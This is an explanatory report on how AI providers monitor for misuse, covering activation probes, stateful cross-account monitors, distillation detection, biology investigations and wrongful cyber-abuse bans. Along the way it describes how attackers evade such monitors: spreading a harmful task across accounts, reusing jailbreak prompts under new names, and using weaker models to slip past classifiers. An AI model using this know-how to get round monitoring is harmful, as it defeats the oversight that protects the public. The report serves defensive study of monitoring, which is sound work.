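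The labels behind these results are uncertain too. A single Gemma model wrote the agents' responses and simulated their tool results, and another language model marked where the harm began in the split tasks. In a check of 40 runs, two different models picked exactly the same message as the start of the harm 67.5% of the time. Some of the apparent timing errors may therefore come from the labels.

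### Reflection AI's cyber probe

A probe can also learn to locate harm if its training examples show where the harm is. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided agent runs into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model then worked through a series of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless, leaving it unlabelled if the answer was unclear. They trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks.

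The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations entering one layer of Beam. Unlike a simple linear probe, it carries a small memory from token to token, so its score can reflect what happened earlier in the run.

The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a validation set, then tested the probe on 6,282 new runs. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless new runs, slightly over the target.

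The probe's lead over Kimi K3 almost disappears when the task is only to recognise that a run contains harm somewhere. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful runs and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. At a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless runs, the probe caught 80.2% and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it learned from labels produced by the same process as the test's correct answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

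Probes trained on chunks of runs were much better at locating harm than probes trained on whole runs. In one matched comparison, training on chunks raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on whole runs was slightly better at classifying whole runs.

The chunk-trained probe still often mistimed its first flag. Among 2,828 harmful runs, it raised that flag in the first harmful chunk 56% of the time, earlier in 10% of runs and later in 28%, and it missed the other 6%. This measure differs from the Oxford harm window, which stays open until the agent achieves the harmful goal, so some of the late flags might still have come in time to prevent damage.

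The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, about a tenth of its rate on the main test, which contained harder cases. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions and also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on a set of single cybersecurity questions. A provider whose customers mostly write ordinary software would therefore see very different false-alarm rates from one whose customers are professional security testers.

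The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam by an automated tester. The share of attempts that succeeded without raising a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the tester had never faced the probe, so the experiment does not measure how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

Running the probe reduced Beam's total output only slightly. With 64 simultaneous users and a fifth graphics processor set aside for the probe, output fell by 0.6%, although output per processor, counting all five, fell by about a fifth. When the probe instead shared one of the four processors that ran Beam, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

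### Why most flags are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

Here π is the share of runs that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million agent runs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 5%. The monitor flags about 93 of the harmful runs and about 500,000 of the harmless ones, so only about one flag in 5,400 is correct.

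The same monitor would look excellent on a benchmark where half the runs were harmful, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore reported recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of the F1 score, a common measure that depends on how many of the test cases are harmful.

Now suppose the provider sends every flagged run to a second detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

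| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 93 | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| After both detectors | 84 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The second detector removes 99% of the false flags but misses about nine of the harmful runs. Roughly one flag in 61 is now correct. If each flag takes an analyst ten minutes to check, the provider needs more than 100 analysts working eight hours a day. If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, nearly all of the bans would be wrongful.

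This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, so a harmless run flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless run to be flagged by the second. This is unlikely, because the harmless runs that the first detector flags include the most confusing ones, such as authorised security tests. If the second detector also flags 10% of those harmless runs, the provider has 50,000 false flags a day and only about one flag in 600 is correct. Combining different kinds of detector should help, although Anthropic's evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes comes from attacks, not harmless traffic.

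For half of its final flags to be correct, the provider could raise only 84 false ones a day, or fewer than one per 100,000 harmless runs. Few tests are large enough to show that a detector has a false-positive rate this low. At the stricter threshold, Kimi K3 flagged none of Reflection AI's 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculated that its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.12%. At 10 million runs a day, that rate would produce up to 12,000 false flags daily.

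A provider can improve its chance of detecting misuse by using a stateful monitor, which adds evidence from a customer's earlier conversations or from related accounts to the score of the current run.

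## Detecting misuse spread across accounts

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can only detect harm that shows up in that transcript. People can divide a harmful task among several conversations or accounts so that each part looks innocent. The evidence of harm then lies in how the parts fit together, so a low score for each part may be correct, and a more accurate monitor of the same kind would still miss the harm.

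Misuse can also be spread across several questions from one account. In January 2025, somebody set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used this case to argue that defenders should examine a user's questions together. To test the idea, they needed questions that a safe model would refuse and a weak model could not answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, but 48% of the milder questions that their automated attack derived from them.

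The proposed defence kept a record of each user's queries and answers and blocked the user once signs of misuse built up. It relied on users keeping the same account. That is reasonable to assume of bank staff who sign in under their own names, but anyone can open a new account with a public chatbot.

A year later, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped this assumption and compared activity across all accounts. They first tested a standard monitor, a language model that judges one conversation at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly all the attacks that stayed inside one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

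### Grouping requests by meaning

The stateful monitor they built handles each new request in five steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of related requests from any account.
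4. It stores the request and its score in the closest cluster and discards exact duplicates.
5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious activity from other sessions, a judge reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and allows or refuses it. All other requests go through.

The matching rule in the third step is:

j* = the cluster j for which e · c_j is largest

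Here e is the new request's embedding and c_j is the centre of cluster j. The dot product e · c_j multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is larger when the texts are more alike. If the largest dot product is below a set threshold, the monitor opens a new cluster centred on the request. Otherwise, the monitor adds the request to cluster j* and updates that cluster's centre.

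A cluster needs review if its k highest scores add up to more than a second threshold and at least k of its entries score above a minimum. The second condition prevents one high-scoring entry from triggering the review by itself. Suppose k is four, the total must exceed 1.8 and the minimum is 0.3. Four requests from four accounts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. A standard monitor that refuses requests at 0.8 would allow all four, but their total is 1.85, so the judge reads them when the next related request arrives.

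Under its instructions, the judge should treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It should not refuse a request merely because the request mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

A provider could regroup all its past conversations whenever a request arrived, but the work would grow with the square of their number and delay every answer. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts past conversations into topics, can do this kind of grouping because nobody is waiting for an answer. Brown and colleagues give the cost of their method per request as:

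cost = standard monitor + ( dM + M log M ) + q × C

Comparing the request with every cluster centre takes dM work, where d is the number of values in the embedding and M is the number of clusters. Sorting the results takes M log M. C is the work of running the judge, and q is 1 if the monitor calls the judge and 0 if it does not.

With a million past transcripts grouped into 10,000 clusters, and embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, comparing a request with every transcript would take a billion multiplications. Comparing it with only the cluster centres takes 10 million, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a language model. The judge requires the most computation, but few requests reach it, and about 99% of requests in the researchers' tests had almost no added delay.

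### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among recordings of harmless coding-agent sessions and web chats. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. In the table, a campaign is all the activity in one attack.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
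|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations to catch the same share of campaigns. But even the table's lowest rate, 1.47%, would interrupt about 147,000 harmless runs a day at a provider that handles 10 million.

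The stateful monitor also tended to catch campaigns sooner. On the researchers' measure of the slowest detections, it let through 25.4 harmful steps at the setting that caught 85% of campaigns, while the standard monitor let through 37.2 at a setting that caught 68.3%.

These recall figures are based on a lenient measure for both monitors, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. The attacker might already have what they needed, or might carry on from another account. The standard monitor also did much better here than in the earlier test, which used a different set of tasks. To compare the monitors, the researchers treated all the exercises as forbidden, although security students attempt such exercises every day. They did not recommend this rule as a policy.

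### Why the advantage narrows

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. At a ratio of ten to one, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns while refusing no more than 3.09% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations to catch 85.0% of campaigns. The gap in recall was between 6 and 12 percentage points at ten to one and about 11 at a hundred to one, but these gaps are hard to compare because the false positive rates differed.

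A stateful monitor's results depend on the other requests in the cluster, whereas a standard monitor gives a request the same score regardless of other traffic. Suppose a cluster contains five requests from an attack, and 2% of its harmless requests look equally suspicious. If there are 50 harmless requests, only one does. If there are 5,000, a hundred do, and the judge may read ten entries without seeing any part of the attack.

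Harmful runs may be far rarer in real traffic than in the simulation. In the earlier example of 100 harmful runs among 10 million, there are about 100,000 harmless runs for each harmful one, a thousand times the largest ratio the researchers report. The provider could lower the ratio by using the stateful monitor only on runs about one subject. If all the harmful runs and one in a thousand harmless runs concerned breaking into computers, the ratio would fall to about a hundred to one. But many of the remaining harmless runs would be security tests that look like attacks.

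Clusters also group requests by subject, regardless of who sent them. When a serious software flaw becomes public, thousands of administrators may ask similar questions on the same day. If an attacker asks one too, the judge could refuse an administrator's request partly because of what the attacker asked.

Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with a full view of its scores and clusters. They found that the monitor sometimes split related requests between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that old, ambiguous entries kept causing false alarms. The researchers responded by drawing evidence from several nearby clusters and ranking the stored entries by how suspicious they were.

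The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused versions of the same prompt under new user names. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but the length of a single conversation made little further difference after a few thousand tokens. Real attackers may leave fewer such traces, since the six testers used 1,159 user names, an average of almost 200 each. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

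### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real operation that the company's threat intelligence team found and stopped. As Brown and colleagues summarise it, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets around the world. Individual requests looked like small pieces of defensive security work, but Anthropic recognised the operation after piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions.

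The logs therefore contained enough evidence to expose the campaign, at least to investigators who knew which sessions to compare. The case is weaker evidence that automatic monitoring would work, because the investigators worked backwards from activity that had already happened, while a stateful monitor has to pick out the connected sessions from millions of unrelated ones in time to prevent the next step.

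Piecing cases together by hand also gets harder as the number of cases grows. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this suspected state-sponsored group's methods had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same coordination.

### Signals from accounts

Providers can also look for signs that one person or organisation controls several accounts, whatever the requests are about, though every such sign has innocent explanations.

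| Signal | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | One organisation pays for all the accounts | A company buys accounts for its staff |
| Use of a proxy, a relay that hides where a request came from | The user wants to conceal their location | An employee connects through a company network or privacy service |
| Coordinated timing | One program runs the accounts | Many businesses schedule jobs for the same hour |
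| Repeated prompts | The accounts work on one project | Customers use the same popular template |

When a provider compares many accounts, a single shared signal is weak evidence that two of them are related. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If unrelated accounts share a certain signal in only one pair in a million, the provider gets about 500,000 false links. Requiring a match on a second signal, equally rare and independent of the first, would reduce the expected number of false links to less than one. The true number would be higher, because colleagues may share both an office network and a company card.

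Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company combined such signals. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from distilling Claude without permission. In February, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

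Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, which suggested that somebody was spreading one workload across them. Anthropic saw a different clue in MiniMax's traffic, nearly half of which moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also used IP addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

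A single request would rarely have been enough to reveal distillation. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which any business might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A stateful monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built would probably miss this pattern because the requests would get low suspicion scores and the monitor discards exact duplicates, even though repetition is one of the main signs of distillation. Providers need separate detectors that count repeated patterns.

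Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Google inferred the campaign's purpose from the breadth of the questions and said its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed the distillation attempts it saw to researchers and private companies around the world. It advises any organisation that offers a model as a service to monitor for such attempts, including businesses with small specialised models that a competitor might copy.

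### The Alibaba case

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign it had measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July. It said the operators wanted Claude's written reasoning as training data, and that every request in their data-collection system included the same added instruction.

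At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A busy software company could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's volume would have caught honest customers or missed the campaign.

The operators used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, with proxies and virtual payment cards that made them harder to link. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company, so even a correct link between two accounts did not prove that the same organisation had written their prompts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because banning them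 one at a time achieves little.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic alleged a smaller total of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The later total covers a different period, but at the earlier rate the extra weeks alone would not account for the increase. Either the campaign grew sharply or Anthropic later linked more traffic to it.

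Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it reported on the dispute (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*), and does not appear to have answered the September figures publicly. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusation was meant to hold back China's technology and that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.

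China's Commerce Ministry has rejected similar accusations about Moonshot. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the ministry's position that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was widespread in both countries.

Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's accusations because Anthropic holds the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Three US security agencies also named Alibaba in a September report. But according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly championed that investigation, so the report is not fully independent support. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies warned in July against confusing legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection.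 A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

A provider can detect the volume, repetition and false identities without settling that legal question. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. A university that runs thousands of similar prompts to evaluate Claude could pass this check, but Anthropic may still need to ask how the university plans to use the answers.

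## Investigating alerts when the work may be legitimate

A provider can check who holds an account, but it also has to judge the purpose of their work. A contract with the three clinics would have established the purpose of Larkfield's work, but no document can establish the purpose of a virologist's dual-use experiment.

### From alert to decision

An investigation starts with triage, in which analysts decide which alerts to read first. When misuse is rare, most flags are false, so analysts can't give them all equal attention. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Severe harms deserve priority even when the safeguards worked, because someone whose request was blocked can try again elsewhere. In one of the biology cases below, a classifier had blocked every request, but Anthropic investigated anyway because its staff were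 worried about the subject and the institution.

The analyst then reads the rest of the account's history. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for price quotes and draft tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write a director briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Those briefings changed the meaning of all the earlier requests.

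Linking accounts widens the search but makes mistakes more harmful. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russia-based team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so an analyst who read those eight would have found nothing wrong. In such cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the people involved. If a link is mistaken, the provider bans someone whose own log contains no evidence of misuse.

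Attribution, or establishing who is behind the activity, often remains incomplete. Anthropic believed that a user who drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon had ties to a Chinese defence manufacturer, but it could not name the organisation. It banned the account anyway, because the work broke its rules on weapons and the user was in a region it does not serve. Attribution matters more when a provider wants to warn a government or recognise the same people when they return. Anthropic's investigators no longer rely on skill as a clue to who is responsible, because AI now lets individuals run operations that once needed a well-funded team.

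The provider must also choose how severely to act. It can warn the customer, restrict some capabilities, suspend access while it asks questions, or impose a ban. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic bases warnings to businesses that use its API on the level of violations across the whole account, so a deployer with thousands of users could be warned because of a few of them. OpenAI warns users about certain violations and gives them time to stop. It may also temporarily suspend an account that it suspects an intruder has taken over.

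A customer whose account has been stolen is easy to mistake for an attacker. In one group of extortion cases, thieves took a company's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the logs, the attacks would have appeared to come from the company. Cancelling the key would stop the thieves, so a permanent ban would mainly hurt the company.

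Engineers can then use the case to improve the detectors. After its weapons investigations, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. Detectors may still miss work that looks less obviously harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who got help with debugging and supporting infrastructure, although the company's models had refused their direct requests for exploits. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical clues with other companies, but found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities it could not have obtained from public sources.

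### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report describes five investigations of biological research. The company did not name the institutions or countries, and it withheld many scientific details. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. It also said the users had got around its regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research.

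The first investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya. This mosquito-borne virus can cause severe pain for weeks. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic looked further and found a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

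Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform but did not cite a specific rule as the reason. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research. The documents described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, which might be accurate or might be an attempt to make the work sound safer. Anthropic inferred from the documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

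In the same month, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher had used two weaker, less heavily protected models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The researcher had a credible institutional background but had hidden their location and used an automatically generated name with a privacy-focused email service. Labels on the genetic data suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic banned the account, again without naming a specific rule.

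The third case involved orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. In about an hour, a user had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory. The stated aim was to find a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system and confirm that removing it makes the virus less harmful. No classifier blocked the request, partly because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

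The account raised further concerns. Somebody had created it shortly before use with a random email address, and its logins came through proxies that an already banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who treated all its traffic as one person's work could have attributed one customer's virology and another's laboratory to a single suspect who didn't exist. Anthropic banned this account too, and gave no reason specific to the virology.

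In the fourth case, a researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules could serve as starting points for paralysing agents. The researcher cited papers on the dual-use risks of protein design, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. International assessments had also raised concerns about this class of toxins in the same country. Anthropic's classifier let nearly all the work through. The company banned the account in May for evading its regional restrictions.

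The researcher in the fifth case used Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme, again with mostly medical aims. The most suspicious evidence was that the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague in quarterly progress reports. As before, the classifier allowed most of the work, and Anthropic cited a breach of its regional policy as the reason for the ban.

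### How much the context reveals

Some of these signals are weak evidence of harmful intent. Anyone who uses Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve must get around the restrictions, whether they are designing a weapon or writing a thesis on soil bacteria, so a hidden location is almost no evidence of purpose among those users. A conscientious scientist would also cite papers on dual-use risk. Deliberately vague progress reports are more troubling, though a researcher might write them to protect unpublished results.

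The military institute was a stronger reason to investigate, but armies also develop vaccines for their soldiers. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic chose caution because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences.

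Regional rules made that caution easier to apply because Anthropic could show that an account had broken them without proving anything about the scientist's intentions. It would need another reason to ban a London laboratory that sent the same requests, so these bans provide little guidance on what scientific work the company prohibits.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Although the search covered only institutions that Anthropic considered a concern, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

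### Trusted access as an alternative

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work. It therefore argued that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public.

These cases are a poor test of the claim about classifiers, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and it allowed the venom and toxin research by design. A stricter classifier could have blocked both projects, along with many attempts to develop medicines. The better argument for the claim is that no classifier can distinguish between two people who send the same words.

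Even the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect test of sincerity would have cleared them.

That history also weakens the case for trusted access, because a state weapons programme can supply real scientists, a real laboratory and a respectable research plan. Vetting should work better against impostors and people without institutional backing. It can also impose conditions that a filter can't, such as laboratory security checks and a named person who must answer questions about the logs. But nobody can infer from five banned users how many dangerous applicants a vetting process would catch.

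"Only" is also too strong if safety is the sole aim, because Anthropic could refuse expert biology to everyone, or offer it only on weaker models, as it effectively did with the bird flu researcher. Vetting is worth considering because those policies would sacrifice useful research. Anthropic expects to combine filters for the most dangerous material with trusted access for beneficial work.

Existing programmes select mainly by organisation. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would offer its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected business customers. These customers had to conduct legitimate research, aim to improve human health and maintain strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for its mainline models, in which organisations must explain who they are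 and what they plan to do.

In August 2026, Anthropic still kept professional biology off its Fable models and sent requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

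Two biosecurity experts who reviewed Anthropic's September report before publication thought the cases justified concern. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told The New York Times that seemingly legitimate research could let malicious users "hide in plain sight". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable. Volz reports that Weber also called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber's description goes well beyond Anthropic's findings, since the company did not claim to know what the research was for.

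Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic withheld the identities and most of the evidence. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company kept making claims nobody could verify. The complaint is correct, although Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, because naming innocent scientists could endanger them.

Vetting may favour scientists at large institutions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but the program is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A scientist who works independently or at a small laboratory could have an excellent project and still not qualify. A scientist in an unsupported country may have no legitimate way to get access.

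More than 100 scientists have called for tighter restrictions on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models, according to Axios. These restrictions would limit a model's capabilities before anyone has to judge its users, but they could also make the model less useful to the scientists whom trusted access is meant to serve.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Investigators have far more confirmed cases of misuse in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough evidence for a detailed analysis.

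For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. For example, "lateral movement" is the tactic of moving from one computer to others inside a network. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

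They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

risk = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat component covers intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Vulnerability measures how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and impact covers actual or possible consequences. Safety classifiers and human investigators contributed to the impact scores. Claude graded technical skill from the account's prompts and tool use.

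Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, and only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk of any technique, and those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Several signs that investigators traditionally use were much less informative. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in that score. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score. Whether an account used a chat window, the API or a coding agent made no measurable difference.

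The espionage campaign of 2025 shows why a count of techniques can mislead. It received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Its operators had built software that let Claude chain the techniques together and choose many of the next steps itself. ATT&CK had no category for that kind of coordination. In response, Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to the techniques most associated with high scores and began developing signals for attacks that an agent carries out over many steps.

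The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the increase. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says only that the figures are consistent with AI making attackers more of a threat.

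Analysts should be careful about using these results to decide whether a new account is malicious. Every account in the study had already been banned, so the researchers could compare dangerous attackers only with less dangerous ones. Lateral movement could be a good sign of high risk among attackers and still be common among honest security testers. Anthropic tries to address this problem with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using its models for some work that would otherwise look suspicious.

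### Disputed flags for cyber abuse

OpenAI had to undo one such mistake in autumn 2026, in a case involving reverse engineering, which means taking apart software or a device to learn how it works. People do this to find flaws they can exploit, but also to repair products or check what data a television sends to its manufacturer.

A security researcher who posts as @log4j examined their own Samsung television with OpenAI's help and published a write-up. Two days later, on October 23, OpenAI deactivated the researcher's account, along with about $500 in credit, for "cyber abuse". The researcher denied having used the service to find malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits. OpenAI restored the account 11 days after the ban and apologised, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). OpenAI's email admitted the mistake but did not mention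 reverse engineering or any change of policy.

Other users had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reported bans from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to October 12. Two weeks later, an OpenAI employee said that the blocks were mostly accidental, that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering, and that a fix was coming. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals but no bans.

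Such errors can also drive users to models the provider can't monitor. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, expected this work to move to models that people run on their own computers. If honest researchers switch to those models, the provider loses customers, and if malicious users follow, it also loses the logs it might have used to catch them.

Complaints on OpenAI's forum are harder to assess. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a user reported losing an account in June 2026 after testing the security of an app their own team was building. OpenAI had rejected the appeal and called its decision final. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter thought they were banned for pasting security specialists' CVs into ChatGPT, and doubted that a person had read the appeal because the rejection looked like a form letter.

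Both explanations are plausible, since the words in a penetration tester's CV overlap with those in an attacker's plan. But the people who posted these explanations had an interest in the outcome, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare their stories with the logs. A standard reply is also weak evidence that no person reviewed a case, because a reviewer could send the same text after reading the whole case.

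Some wrongful bans were caused by a software fault rather than an ambiguous task. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about accounts lost to a bug, and a reply on the forum confirmed that a fault had incorrectly deactivated some of them. The reply told users who had not got their accounts back to open a support ticket. A provider that can identify everyone affected by a fault could restore their accounts without waiting for them to ask.

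### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic lets banned users log in to fill out an appeal form, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review. Users can also dispute a warning by email. The company says its Safeguards team can investigate further, but it warned of slow responses after a recent launch. A correct decision after several weeks may come too late for someone whose job depends on the account.

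The company also publishes figures on bans, which cover all causes and not only dangerous misuse:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
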